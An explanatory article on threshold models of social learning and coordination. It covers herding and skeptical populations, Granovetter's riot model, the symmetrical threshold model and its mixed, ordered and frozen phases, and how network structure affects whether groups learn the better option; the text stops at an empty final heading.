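# Herding and skeptical populations: how a threshold of trust in the majority shapes social learning and coordination games

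## What it means to follow or discount the majority

In social learning, people revise their beliefs and choices after watching what others do, seeing how it turned out, or talking to them. Game theory studies the related case where the value of one person's choice depends on what other people choose. Economists, sociologists and physicists have built many models that combine the two, most of them very simple. In these, each idealized person ("agent") in a population holds one of two options, looks at what the others hold, and then keeps or changes her own.

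In several of these models, an agent becomes willing to change her choice when the share of others making the opposite choice exceeds a threshold, T. With a T of 0.3, she starts to reconsider once more than 30 percent of the people she observes have chosen differently, and with a T of 0.7, only once more than 70 percent have. A population is herding if T is below one half and skeptical if T is above one half.

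### Evidence and payoffs

Suppose that each student at a university uses one of two messaging apps, A or B. A student who uses B notices that most of her classmates use A. In *Network Effects*, a textbook chapter on choices that gain value as more people make them, Easley and Kleinberg (2010) distinguish two reasons this might matter to her.

One reason to follow the majority is that her classmates may know something she doesn't. Perhaps A loses fewer messages, and some of them learned this after losing messages on B. A's popularity doesn't make it a better app in this case, but her classmates' choices are evidence about which app is better, so copying them can be sensible even when her own experience points to B.

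Formal models represent each person's experience as a private signal, a piece of evidence that only she sees and that is right with probability p, above one half. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this research, starts with the case in which one of two options is better and, before anyone has evidence, each is equally likely to be the better one. A student whose signal favors A should then assign probability p to A being better. If p is 0.6, she will be right only six times in ten.

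If 101 such students compared their signals and went with the majority, however, they would pick the better app about 98 percent of the time. This gain is the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of pooled independent judgments to be more accurate than a typical single judgment. *Networks* (2016), a survey of the economics of networks, makes the same point about a product of unknown quality: a large population could judge it almost perfectly if it properly pooled what its members privately know. The gain depends on the judgments being independent. If ninety of the students had copied the first eleven, the head count would look just as impressive but contain far less evidence.

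The other reason to care about the majority is that matching its choice can be directly useful, apart from any evidence that choice gives about quality. A messaging app is more useful to a student when her friends are on it, even if everybody agrees that a rival app is better software. Easley and Kleinberg give the examples of a fax machine, which is useless if nobody else owns one, and a computer operating system, which attracts more programs when it is popular.

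The economist W. Brian Arthur built a well-known model of this effect. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short exposition, sets out the payoffs. Customers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B, but each also values a technology more for every existing user it has. Suppose a student values app B at 10 and app A at 4, and each existing user of an app adds half a point to its value. She picks B as long as A leads by fewer than 12 users. Once A leads by more than 12, she picks A against her own taste. Every later student like her does the same, and those who already preferred A also pick it, so the lead can only grow.

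The population is then in lock-in, a state it does not leave under its own rules. A population can lock in on the better app or the worse one. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) emphasizes the case in which early chance events commit an economy to a technology that is not the most efficient.

The difference between the two reasons matters in practice. Suppose a trusted laboratory tests both apps and publishes results showing that B is clearly better. The student no longer has a reason to prefer A if she was drawn to it only because she took her classmates' choices as evidence, but the results change little if she was drawn to A because her friends use it, since they are still there.

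Real cases often mix the two, and sometimes add a wish for approval. In *Conformity Concerns*, Orzach (2026) models people who are unsure both about a fact and about what their peers like, and who want others to see them as close to the average. He calls this wish conformity and distinguishes it from coordination, the wish to choose the same action as others. His leading example is student drinking. He cites a 1998 experiment by Schroeder and Prentice in which undergraduates who learned what their classmates really thought about alcohol later drank roughly 40 percent less than those who received only information about health risks. The classmates' opinions evidently mattered to these students for reasons other than what they implied about health.

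### Coordination games

A situation is a game when the payoff of one person's choice depends on what another person chooses. In a coordination game, each player does best by making the same choice as the other. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on, since either side works as long as everyone picks the same one.

The two sides of the road are equally good, but one app may be better than the other. The payoffs below come from *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), with the apps added as labels. In each cell, the first number is the student's payoff and the second is her friend's.

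| | Friend uses A | Friend uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Student uses A** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Student uses B** | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both agreements are stable, or Nash equilibria, because neither player gains by switching alone. Switching from A to B would reduce a player's payoff from 4 to 2, and switching from B to A would reduce it from 3 to 0. Agreement on A is payoff-dominant because it gives both players a higher payoff, 4 rather than 3.

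Agreement on A is also riskier. Suppose the student has no idea which app her friend will choose and treats the two as equally likely. Choosing A then brings her 4 or 0, an average of 2, while choosing B brings her 2 or 3, an average of 2.5. Agreement on B is therefore risk-dominant, meaning safer when one is unsure what the other will do. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning* uses the worst case as its standard, which also favors B because a student on B gets at least 2, while a student on A may get nothing. The two standards can differ in other games.

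If the student's friend uses A with probability q, then A brings the student 4q on average and B brings her 2q + 3(1 − q), so A is the better choice only when q is above 0.6. Two people who would both be happier on A may therefore stay on B because neither is more than 60 percent confident that the other will use A.

### The threshold

*Learning and coordinating in a multilayer network* (Lugo and San Miguel, 2014) introduced T, a measure of doubt about the wisdom of the crowd, in a model of two groups that must coordinate with each other. Each agent works out what share of the people she learns from are making the opposite choice to hers. She doubts her own choice if that share is larger than T and is socially content if it is smaller.

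Lugo and San Miguel compare T to an older idea from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. In his model, a person takes up a new idea or product only when social pressure reaches a certain level. His model is about joining something new, whereas T works in both directions, applying to a student on A who sees too much of B and to a student on B who sees too much of A.

Three students with different thresholds show how the rule works.

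| | 30% of others disagree | 60% of others disagree | 90% of others disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 0.2** | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |
| **T = 0.5** | content | unsettled | unsettled |
| **T = 0.8** | content | content | unsettled |

The student with a T of 0.2 belongs to the herding type. She has doubts when 30 percent disagree with her, even though she is in the majority. The student with a T of 0.8 is skeptical. She can have a clear majority against her without having doubts, but she does have them when 90 percent disagree. The student with a T of 0.5 follows the majority, and papers differ on whether to call her skeptical. Lugo and San Miguel do, while Lugo, González-Avella and San Miguel (2018), in *Chimera and anticoordination states in learning dynamics*, use the word only for values above 0.5. A student with a T of 0 has doubts if even one person disagrees, and a student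 with a T of 1 never does, because the share who disagree cannot exceed 100 percent.

An "unsettled" agent is willing to change but may not do so. Depending on the rest of the model, she may switch at once, or she may look for someone who is doing better than she is and copy that person, staying where she is if she finds nobody.

Whom a student can see also matters. The simplest assumption is a complete graph, in which everyone observes everyone else, so all users of A face the same share of opponents. A student who sees only ten friends, rather than the whole university, may find that most of them use an app that hardly anybody else uses.

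The line is drawn at one half because the two camps add up to the whole population. In a complete graph with 60 percent of students on A and 40 percent on B, users of A see 40 percent disagreeing with them, and users of B see 60 percent. With a T of 0.5, only the minority on B is unsettled. With a T of 0.3, everyone is unsettled, including the majority, and with a T of 0.7, no one is.

T is best thought of as a trait of the agent, separate from the payoffs, and it cannot be derived from them. In the game above, a student who cared only about her payoff, and who expected to deal with a classmate picked at random, would leave A once more than 40 percent of the others were on B, and would leave B once more than 60 percent were on A. Her two thresholds would add up to one, and both would be one half if the apps were equally good and a mismatch had a payoff of zero. An agent in the T models has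 the same threshold whichever option she holds, and it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

It is less clear what kind of trait T is, because the two papers describe it differently. The 2014 paper treats it as distrust of the crowd's judgment, which fits the idea that other people's choices are evidence. The 2018 paper describes it as inertia against social pressure and refers to acceptance and approval, which is closer to Orzach's conformity. Both papers use the same inequality. A model built on it can show the effects of a high or low threshold, but not why a person would have one.

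### What "herding" means

Lugo and San Miguel took the labels "herding" and "skeptical" from Cabrales and Uriarte's *Doubts and Equilibria* (2011), which gives each agent a "doubt function" instead of a threshold. The more people share an agent's strategy, the less she doubts it. In that paper, a herding agent trusts the crowd and her doubts stay low. A skeptical agent trusts little, including her own current choice, and has strong doubts however popular that choice is. In the extreme case, she switches continually. The behavior is reversed in Lugo and San Miguel's model, where a skeptical agent has a high threshold T, so she discounts the people who disagree with her and keeps her current strategy.

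A more common confusion comes from how "herding" is used outside these models. When T defines a herding population, the word describes a sensitivity of individuals, whereas elsewhere it usually describes something that happens to a group. *Herding in humans*, a cognitive science review by Raafat, Chater and Frith, defines it as the alignment of people's thoughts or behavior through local interaction, without central coordination. Bikhchandani and colleagues use "herd" to mean a run of people who all make the same choice from some point on.

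They distinguish herding from an information cascade, in which it is rational to ignore one's own information and copy earlier choices, so that later choices reveal nothing new. A cascade produces a herd, but a herd can also form while people are still learning. For example, if the students could see one another's evidence as well as one another's apps, the evidence would accumulate until they all settled on the better app. Specialists have not always used the terms this way. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that Abhijit Banerjee, in one of the founding papers on cascades, used "herding" for essentially what they call a cascade.

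Research on financial markets shows why the difference between sensitivity and outcome matters. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say that an investor herds if she would have made an investment on her own but drops it when she finds that others have stayed away, or the reverse. This definition is about sensitivity, because it depends on what influences her decision. They contrast it with "spurious herding", in which many investors do the same thing because they face the same facts. For example, when interest rates jump, investors can all sell shares without any of them following the others.

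It is hard, and perhaps impossible, to distinguish these using trading records alone. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticized earlier empirical work for simply interpreting clusters of similar trades as herd behavior. Laboratory experiments can do better by having subjects report their beliefs as well as their choices, as Çelen and Kariv (2004) did in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*.

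So people can end up alike without being sensitive to one another at all, and sensitivity doesn't guarantee that they will. A student with a low threshold, such as a T of 0.2, reacts to a minority whichever app she uses, so she is as ready to leave the majority as to join it.

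## One population with a single threshold: agreement, endless switching or deadlock

Some of the earliest threshold models described one-way choices, where people can join something but not leave it. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot may break out. Each person has a threshold, the number of others she must see rioting before she joins. Granovetter treats it as the point where the benefits of rioting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The risk of arrest falls as more people riot, so a cautious person may join a large riot but not a small one.

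Suppose the thresholds of 100 people run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone else. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first window would still break, but no one else would join because they would all be waiting for at least two rioters.

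The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. Yet Granovetter points out that a newspaper would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as respectable people watching a lone troublemaker. He concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what their group does.

The same calculation works for any crowd. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less. If a share r of the crowd is rioting now, a share F(r) will be rioting at the next step, and the riot stops growing when F(r) equals r. Granovetter applied this to crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are close together, few people are willing to start. The riot stops at about six people or fewer until the standard deviation of the thresholds reaches about 12.2, where the final number jumps to nearly 100.

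He also considered a city where thresholds are evenly spread and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 percent of these crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14 percent would contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of the crowds would have at most one rioter, even though everyone in a perfectly representative crowd would riot.

### Switching in both directions

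Unlike someone who joins a riot, a student who moves from messaging app B to A can move back. *Ordering dynamics and aging in the Symmetrical Threshold model* (Abella, González-Avella and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a model that allows this. Its rules are the same for both options, neither option is correct, and everyone has the same T. At each step, one randomly chosen agent switches if she is unsettled, whether or not anyone else is doing better, and otherwise stays.

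On a complete graph, a single number, the share x of students on A, describes the whole population. The share on B is 1 − x.

App A gains a user when the model picks a student on B and she switches. The chance of picking a student on B is 1 − x. She sees a share x of the others on A, so she switches only if x is larger than T. App A loses a user when the model picks a student on A, which has probability x, and she switches, which requires 1 − x to be larger than T. The rate at which the share on A changes is the gain minus the loss:

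dx/dt = (1 − x) θ(x − T) − x θ(1 − x − T)

Here θ is the step function, which equals 1 if the number in its brackets is positive and 0 if it is negative, so it turns each of the two flows on or off. Each student gets, on average, one chance to switch per unit of time. The equation is exact for a very large population.

Suppose 70 percent of the students start on A.

| | Students on A see 30% disagreeing | Students on B see 70% disagreeing | Long-run outcome |
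|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 0.2** | switch | switch | an even split, with endless switching |
| **T = 0.4** | stay | switch | everyone on A |
| **T = 0.6** | stay | switch | everyone on A |
| **T = 0.8** | stay | stay | 70% on A and 30% on B, with nobody moving |

With a T of 0.2, students switch in both directions and the equation becomes dx/dt = 1 − 2x. More students leave A than join it because more of them are on A. A's share falls to about 53 percent after one unit of time and then settles near one half, but each student still switches every time her turn comes. Abella and colleagues call this the mixed phase.

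When T is 0.4 or 0.6, agents switch only from B to A, so dx/dt = 1 − x. The share on B shrinks from 30 percent to 11 percent after one unit of time and to 1.5 percent after three. This is the ordered phase, which ends in full agreement. The share shrinks equally fast for both thresholds, because T determines whether agents switch in a given direction but not how fast they do.

With a T of 0.8, both flows are off and the population stays at its starting split. This is the frozen phase.

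The outcome depends on how T compares with the two camps' starting shares. If T is below the minority's share, everyone switches, and if it is above the majority's share, nobody does. The population reaches agreement only if T is between the two shares. For example, if the majority starts with a share of 0.7, T must be between 0.3 and 0.7. If T is exactly 0.5, any lead at the start grows into full agreement.

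A herding population with a T of 0.3 and a skeptical one with a T of 0.7 therefore each reach agreement from the same starting points, those where one app has more than 70 percent of the students. Whether T is below or above one half determines what happens from other starting points, where the herding population keeps switching and the skeptical one is stuck.

An observer who arrived late could tell these two failures apart. A frozen population keeps its starting split, so she could see which app was ahead at the beginning. A mixed population ends up near an even split wherever it started, so she could learn nothing about its past from a head count.

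Small groups can also escape endless switching by luck. Suppose ten students have a T of 0.3 and five use each app. The split changes at random as they switch, and eventually reaches eight to two, after about 18 individual decisions on average. The eight then stop switching, because each sees only two of the nine others disagreeing, and the other two switch to join them. In a population of 2,500, the split stays within a few percentage points of even and would practically never become uneven enough for this to happen. A frozen group of any size stays frozen because nobody in it switches.

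Both failures depend on agents using the same threshold for leaving A as for leaving B. Nowak, Grabisch and Sznajd-Weron (2022), in *The threshold model with anticonformity under random sequential updating*, study a rule closer to Granovetter's, in which the threshold applies to only one option. An agent chooses A if at least a share T of the others are on A, and otherwise chooses B. Starting from 70 percent on A, a population with a T of 0.2 moves entirely to A and one with a T of 0.8 moves entirely to B. As long as everyone has the same T and follows the rule, the population always reaches agreement. Under this rule, an agent's thresholds for leaving A and for leaving B add up to one, as they do for a player in a coordination game who cares only about her payoff. Lasting disagreement in the symmetrical model therefore comes from agents who respond to how many others choose each option in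 a way that such a player would not.

### Is a low threshold trust in the crowd?

T looks like a scale of trust in the crowd, from trusting people at the low end to doubtful people at the high end. The name "herding population" suggests this reading, as does Lugo and San Miguel's description of T as doubt about the crowd's wisdom.

The problem with it is that in the example above, where T is 0.2, students on A leave a 70 percent majority to follow the other 30 percent, whereas people who trusted the crowd would stay.

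An agent follows the majority only if T is near one half. Abella and colleagues note that their model reduces to majority rule when T is exactly one half. An agent with a lower T leaves some majorities she belongs to, and an agent with a higher T refuses to join some majorities. The further T is from one half, the larger these majorities can be.

An agent with a low T is still a herder, not a contrarian, by the definitions in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Social Imitation beyond Energetics* (Irisarri, Trigal and colleagues, 2025). A herder changes her opinion after meeting several people who hold the opposite one, while an anticonformist changes hers after meeting several people who share it. The student with a T of 0.2 reacts only to disagreement, so she would be content on A if 95 percent of students were on it, whereas an anticonformist on A would want to leave.

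*Homogeneous symmetrical threshold model with nonconformity* (Nowak and Sznajd-Weron, 2019) allows only thresholds of one half and above. In this model, an agent adopts an option if a large enough share of the others hold it. With a threshold of 0.3 and a population split 40 to 60, both options would have enough support, and the rule wouldn't determine which one to adopt. Nowak and Sznajd-Weron considered having the agent choose at random in such cases, but thought this would blur the line between conformity and anticonformity.

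*In search for the social hysteresis* (Nowak and Sznajd-Weron, 2020) lists three possible rules for an agent who finds enough support for both options: always switch, always stay, or choose at random. The behavior of herding populations depends on which rule the agents follow. The agents of Abella and colleagues in effect always switch, which produces the mixed phase.

Suppose instead that they always stayed. A student on B with a T of 0.2 would then move to A only when B had too little support, meaning that at least 80 percent of the others were on A. She would behave like a student with a T of 0.8, and the model would no longer produce endless switching. If she tossed a coin, the switching would continue at half the pace. Nowak and Sznajd-Weron consider staying the most justified choice for modeling opinions.

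It is safer to read T as the amount of disagreement an agent will tolerate. "Trust" describes T somewhat better in models where an unsettled agent looks for someone more successful to copy, because a low T then makes her more willing to look but doesn't guarantee that she will switch.

### Sparse networks and aging

Nobody observes a whole university, so Abella and colleagues also simulated random networks of 40,000 agents with an average of eight neighbors, and found the same three phases. When 75 percent of agents started on one option, thresholds of 0.12 and 0.24 led to endless switching, 0.36 and 0.49 to agreement, and 0.86 to deadlock. Small differences in T often don't matter on such networks. For an agent with exactly eight neighbors, thresholds of 0.26 and 0.36 have the same effect, since both require three neighbors who disagree.

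Deadlock takes a little longer to set in on a sparse network than on a complete graph, where nobody ever moves in the frozen phase. Some agents on a sparse network have neighbors who nearly all disagree with them, and these agents switch before the movement stops. The majority therefore grows somewhat and then gets stuck. This effect weakens as T rises and disappears when T is 1. A simpler approximation that ignores most of this local variation did not produce the frozen phase and predicted agreement however high T was.

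The three phases also appear on a square grid where each agent's neighbors are the eight agents around her. The border between switching and agreement is at a T of 2/8, whatever the starting share. With a T of 4/8 and an even starting split, the grid sometimes ends up divided by a straight line. An agent next to the line has five neighbors on her own side and three across it, so nobody has a reason to switch.

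The authors then added aging, which makes agents less likely to switch the longer they have kept a choice. When selected, an agent who has kept her choice for j time steps reconsiders it with probability 1/(j + 2), which is one half just after a switch and one tenth after eight steps.

On a complete graph, aging delays the outcome without changing it. On sparse networks, aging largely removes endless switching. The population still drifts toward an even split at first, but then moves very slowly toward full agreement, sometimes on the option that began in the minority. With a T of 0.12, the simulations had not reached agreement after a million time steps, so eventual agreement at such low thresholds is an extrapolation.

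A plausible explanation is that aging lets clusters form. An agent whose neighbors mostly agree with her keeps her choice, becomes less likely to change it, and so makes her neighbors less likely to change theirs. Abella and colleagues observed slowly growing patches of agreement on the grid. Such patches can't form on a complete graph, where everyone sees the same share of agents making each choice. Abella and colleagues also found that endless switching returned as they gave agents more neighbors.

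Aging slows the approach to agreement in the ordered phase and has almost no effect on deadlock. Aging or a small population can stop the otherwise endless switching, but neither ends deadlock.

### Noise and anticonformity

People sometimes ignore what others do, or deliberately do the opposite. Nowak and Sznajd-Weron tested both behaviors on a complete graph with thresholds of at least one half.

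In the model with noise, an agent ignores the others with a certain probability, the noise level, and tosses a coin to decide whether to switch. The rest of the time she follows the threshold rule. With a noise level of 10 percent, a population with a T of 0.6 and 70 percent on A settles at 95 percent on A, compared with 100 percent without noise.

More noise shrinks the majority. If the majority falls below T, students on B no longer see enough disagreement to switch back, and the population ends up evenly split. This happens at a noise level of 2(1 − T), which is 80 percent for a T of 0.6 but only 20 percent for a T of 0.9, so agreement is more fragile in more skeptical populations. On a complete graph, lowering the noise again doesn't restore agreement, because an even split is stable for any T above one half.

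With a T of 0.8 and 70 percent of students on A, nobody sees enough disagreement to switch, so students change apps only because of noise, modeled as coin tosses. However rare the tosses are, they eventually end the deadlock and bring the population to an even split rather than agreement. This resembles the mixed phase of a herding population, where individuals also keep changing sides, but the switching is slower. A student with a T of 0.2 switches at every turn, while a student in a noisy deadlock switches only after an occasional coin toss.

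In Granovetter's model, noise can help riots spread. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, allowed rioters to stop and gave everyone a small chance of acting against their threshold, about 3 percent on average. They used crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Without errors, about a quarter of the riots spread to nearly everyone and the rest failed, but with errors, virtually all of them spread to everyone within 25 steps. Groups of ten remained hard to predict, partly because small groups make few errors.

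These cases differ because a stalled riot may be only one or two people short, so someone who joins by accident can set off the rest of the chain. In a deadlock between two apps, people switch by accident in both directions, which pulls the split toward even and away from the point where one camp would be large enough to win over the other.

Nowak and Sznajd-Weron assume that anticonformity, unlike noise, requires a camp larger than T to rebel against. A deadlock has no such camp, so the population stays frozen at 70 to 30. When one camp does exceed T, rebels shrink it. With a T of 0.6 and a 10 percent chance of rebelling, the population settles at 90 percent on A. If the chance of rebelling exceeds 1 − T, the majority shrinks to T and stays there, because it is then too small to trigger either conformity or rebellion.

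### Unequal thresholds

The symmetrical model gives everyone the same T. Granovetter's riot example shows that replacing different people with an average one can be misleading, and this is also true of two-way switching. Suppose half of the students have a T of 0.2 and the other half a T of 0.8, with 70 percent of each half starting on A. Their average T is 0.5, and a population where everyone had that threshold would agree on A. In the divided population, the students with low thresholds switch endlessly and drift toward an even split among themselves, while those with high thresholds stay deadlocked at 70 percent on A. The overall share on A settles at 60 percent.

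Several papers from 2026 examine such differences in related models. In *Robust Action Clusters and Cascades in Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Action Thresholds*, Munif, Couthures and colleagues (2026) give each agent a private opinion that gradually shifts toward her neighbors' public actions. Her threshold is the opinion at which her own action changes, so it differs from T. They prove that a group keeps a common action, whatever outsiders do, exactly when each member gives enough weight to the rest of the group, where the weight needed depends on her threshold. In the simplest case, with two actions and a threshold midway between them, at least half of each member's neighbors must belong to the group.

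Two such groups with different actions can preserve a disagreement forever, even if most other people are easy to persuade. Munif and colleagues found such groups on a grid when thresholds varied, but found none in the final pattern when they gave every agent the average thresholds.

Differences in thresholds can also help a new choice spread. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) reports simulations of 1,000 firms that could adopt digital technology, with an average threshold of 0.70. Including some very receptive firms could start a wave of adoption where equal thresholds did not. But including them wasn't always better than a comparable reduction in the average threshold, and they made a difference only where the network already gave them enough reach. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) also reports that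 many people with low thresholds may not produce a large cascade if the network doesn't link them well enough.

The outcome also depends on how the thresholds are distributed. Nowak and colleagues varied this distribution in their model, where the threshold applies to one option and some agents rebel. When thresholds cluster around a middle value, which they consider typical of real human traits, a new option may need a critical mass of initial adopters to become popular, and fades without it. When thresholds cluster at one or both extremes, the initial share of adopters does not affect the outcome.

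A wide spread of thresholds can also make a population's response smooth even though each person's rule is abrupt. *Modelling opinion dynamics during crises as complex contagion with feedback*, a 2026 paper, derives this by considering a person drawn at random from the population. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she has a 30 percent chance of having a threshold of 0.3 or lower. She therefore has a 30 percent chance of adopting an option that 30 percent of people hold, which means she copies in proportion to popularity. If most thresholds are high, she is less likely to copy at any level of popularity, and especially unlikely to copy an option that few people hold.

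## Learning a correct answer: which thresholds work

In the symmetrical threshold model, neither app is better, so a population can fail to agree but can't choose the wrong one. *Threshold Learning Dynamics in Social Networks* (González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues, 2011; preprint 2010) describes a model where one of two actions has a higher average payoff and the agents have to learn which.

Suppose that app A loses fewer messages than app B, and that students read reviews comparing the two. Each review is a signal that is right with probability p, above one half. At the start, every student reads one review and adopts the app it favors. Then, at each step, one randomly chosen student reads a new review. If it favors the app she already uses, she does nothing. If it favors the other app, she looks at her neighbors (the people she observes) and switches only if more than a share T (τ in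 the paper) of them already use that app.

A student in this model therefore switches only if she receives a signal against her current choice and enough people already make the choice it supports. In the symmetrical model, the second condition was sufficient by itself.

### The range that works

On a complete graph, the share x of students on A again describes the whole population. A gains a user when the model picks a student on B (probability 1 − x), her review is right (probability p), and x is larger than T. It loses a user when the model picks a student on A (probability x), her review is wrong (probability 1 − p), and 1 − x is larger than T. In a very large population,

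dx/dt = p(1 − x) θ(x − T) − (1 − p) x θ(1 − x − T)

where θ is again the step function that turns each flow on or off. One unit of time is long enough for each student to read one review on average.

Everyone begins by following one review, so x starts at p. Students on B then see that a share p of the others disagree with them, and students on A see that a share 1 − p do.

If T is below 1 − p, both groups see enough disagreement to act on a contrary review. People then switch in both directions, and the equation becomes dx/dt = p − x. This is zero when x equals p, so the share on A stays at its starting value, p, while individuals keep switching.

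If T is between 1 − p and p, students on B follow reviews that favor A, but students on A ignore reviews that favor B. The equation becomes dx/dt = p(1 − x), and x rises until everyone uses A.

If T is above p, nobody sees enough support for a change, and the population stays at p.

Everyone learns the better action exactly when T lies between 1 − p and p. If p is 0.6, T must lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

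| | Student on A reads a wrong review, sees 40% on B | Student on B reads a right review, sees 60% on A | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 0.2** | switches | switches | about 60% on A, with endless switching |
| **T = 0.5** | stays | switches | everyone on A |
| **T = 0.8** | stays | stays | 60% on A, with nobody moving |

When T is 0.2, students leave and join app A at the same rate, 24 percent of the population per unit of time in each direction. Each student in effect follows the last review she read. When T is 0.8, each student keeps the app that her first review recommended. In both cases she is right 60 percent of the time, the same as if she had ignored other students' choices.

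When T is 0.5, the share on B falls from 40 percent to 22 percent after one unit of time and to 2 percent after five. González-Avella and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents with these three thresholds and found the outcomes the equation predicts.

Learning in this model is all or nothing. A population with a T of 0.7 stays at 69 percent correct if p is 0.69 but reaches 100 percent if p is 0.71. The same is true for a T of 0.3, because the range of thresholds that work is symmetric around one half. Herding and skeptical populations that are equally extreme therefore need equally good signals. Only a T of exactly one half works for every p above one half.

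The two types of population respond differently when a small majority starts on the worse app. Suppose p is 0.6, but an advertising campaign has put 52 percent of students on B before the reviews begin. In a herding population with a T of 0.45, both camps are large enough for students to switch in either direction. Right reviews outnumber wrong ones, so A's share climbs from 48 percent toward 60. Once it passes 55 percent, students on A stop leaving, and everyone eventually joins them. In a skeptical population with a T of 0.55, neither camp is large enough for anyone to switch, so most students stay on B. If the campaign had put 56 percent on B, both populations would have moved entirely to B, even though most reviews favor A.

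### Information the group already has

A single vote on the initial reviews would do better than a badly placed threshold. Mossel, Neeman and Tamuz (2012), in *Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks*, start from the standard result that, for any p above one half, the probability that such a vote picks the better of two options approaches one as the number of independent voters grows. If 10,000 students read reviews that are right only 51 percent of the time, a vote would choose the better app about 98 percent of the time, whereas the threshold rule works only if T is between 0.49 and 0.51.

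In both the switching population and the frozen one, a visible majority uses the better app at all times. Unlike in the symmetrical model, endless switching doesn't erase this majority, because new reviews keep A's share near p. An outsider who counted users could tell which app was better, but a student with a T of 0.2 or 0.8 considers only whether an app's share exceeds T.

Following the majority is safe on a complete graph, but on other networks it can lose information too. Mossel and colleagues study voters who each form an opinion from one independent signal, then repeatedly adopt the majority opinion among their friends before a final vote. They construct networks in which the final vote has a fixed chance of being wrong, however large the population. They also cite an example by Berger in which a small group of constant size can convert everyone else to its opinion if its members agree.

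The trouble comes from people with unusual positions in the network. Mossel and colleagues prove that the final vote in a large population is almost surely right if many people share each kind of position, so that an unlabeled map of the network wouldn't reveal which of them is which. The proof also covers other rules, including one under which a voter changes her mind only if all her friends disagree with her. These voters may never agree, but counting their opinions still reveals the better option. *Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information* (Tamuz and Tessler, 2013) shows that following the majority also preserves information about the better option on a large family of networks where nobody has more than a fixed number of neighbors.

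### How long the switching lasts

As in the symmetrical model, chance eventually ends the otherwise endless switching in a finite population. If T is 0.2, this happens when one app's share falls below 20 percent.

González-Avella and colleagues measured how long this takes with a p of 0.6 and a T of 0.2, and found that the average time grows exponentially with the size of the population. This happens because each student holds the latest recommendation she received, so the number on A varies like the number of heads when each student tosses a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. In a group of ten, eight or more are often on A. A group of 100 takes on the order of 10,000 units of time to reach the same share, and every ten additional students multiply the wait by roughly two and a half. A population of 1,000 would keep switching for longer than any real group exists, so the researchers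 treat the switching as a lasting phase.

When the switching ends by luck, it nearly always ends on A, the better app. A needs to rise from its usual 60 percent to just over 80, while B would need to reach the same level from 40 percent, which is far less likely.

### Why sparse networks help

When students observe only a few others, a wider range of thresholds works. Chance makes some neighborhoods more favorable to A than the whole population, and others less favorable.

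If p is 0.6 and T is 0.3, students on a complete graph would keep switching, because the 40 percent on B are enough to make anyone on A follow a wrong review. Suppose instead that each student sees only eight others. A student on A then ignores a wrong review if at most two of the eight use B, which is true at the start for 32 percent of the students on A. A student on B follows a right review if at least three of the eight use A, which is true at the start for 95 percent of the students on B. So at first A gains about 23 percent of the population per unit of time and loses only 16 percent.

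The same calculation for the neighborhood sizes that González-Avella and colleagues examined shows how the advantage shrinks.

| Neighbors each student sees | Students on A who would ignore a wrong review | Students on B who would follow a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32% | 95% |
| 24 | 19% | nearly 100% |
| 56 | 5% | nearly 100% |
| 828 | almost none | nearly 100% |

A few students sheltered from the overall majority can be enough for the population to learn the better action. In a simulation with 56 neighbors, clusters formed around that action, which then spread to everyone. With 828 neighbors, hardly anyone sees a sample that differs much from the population, so people keep switching actions as they would on a complete graph.

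Local variation also helps when T is too high. With a T of 0.7 and eight neighbors, a student switches only if her review recommends the other app and at least six of her neighbors already use it. About 32 percent of the students on B have that many neighbors on A, but only 5 percent of the students on A have that many on B. Some students therefore switch, whereas none would on a complete graph, and the early switches favor A by about six to one. Whether the whole population reaches agreement depends on how the clusters grow, which this calculation doesn't determine.

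González-Avella and colleagues tested a square lattice, a random network and a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have very many links. Each network was sparse, with 10,000 agents and an average of eight neighbors per agent. All three showed learning, freezing and endless switching, and a wider range of thresholds led to learning than on a complete graph. On the lattice with p = 0.6, the population reached the better action within about 21 units of time when T was 4/8. When T was 1/8, both actions were still mixed after 2,000 units, and when T was 7/8, the population froze.

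*Pareto-Improvement-Driven Opinion Dynamics Explaining the Emergence of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2025), which uses a different rule for changing opinions, reports that moderate connectivity, rather than the sparsest possible network, works best for reaching consensus on the truth. Too many links hinder this consensus, and so does heavy clustering, where a person's neighbors are mostly neighbors of one another.

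How the links are arranged matters as well as how many there are. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, study voters who start with no information of their own and repeatedly copy or oppose people they meet, including a few committed leaders who never change their minds. Majorities were less accurate on networks dominated by hubs than on rings and similar networks, where most links are local. Hubs make many people's votes change together, so the majority reflects fewer independent judgments.

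### Memory, trust and unequal thresholds

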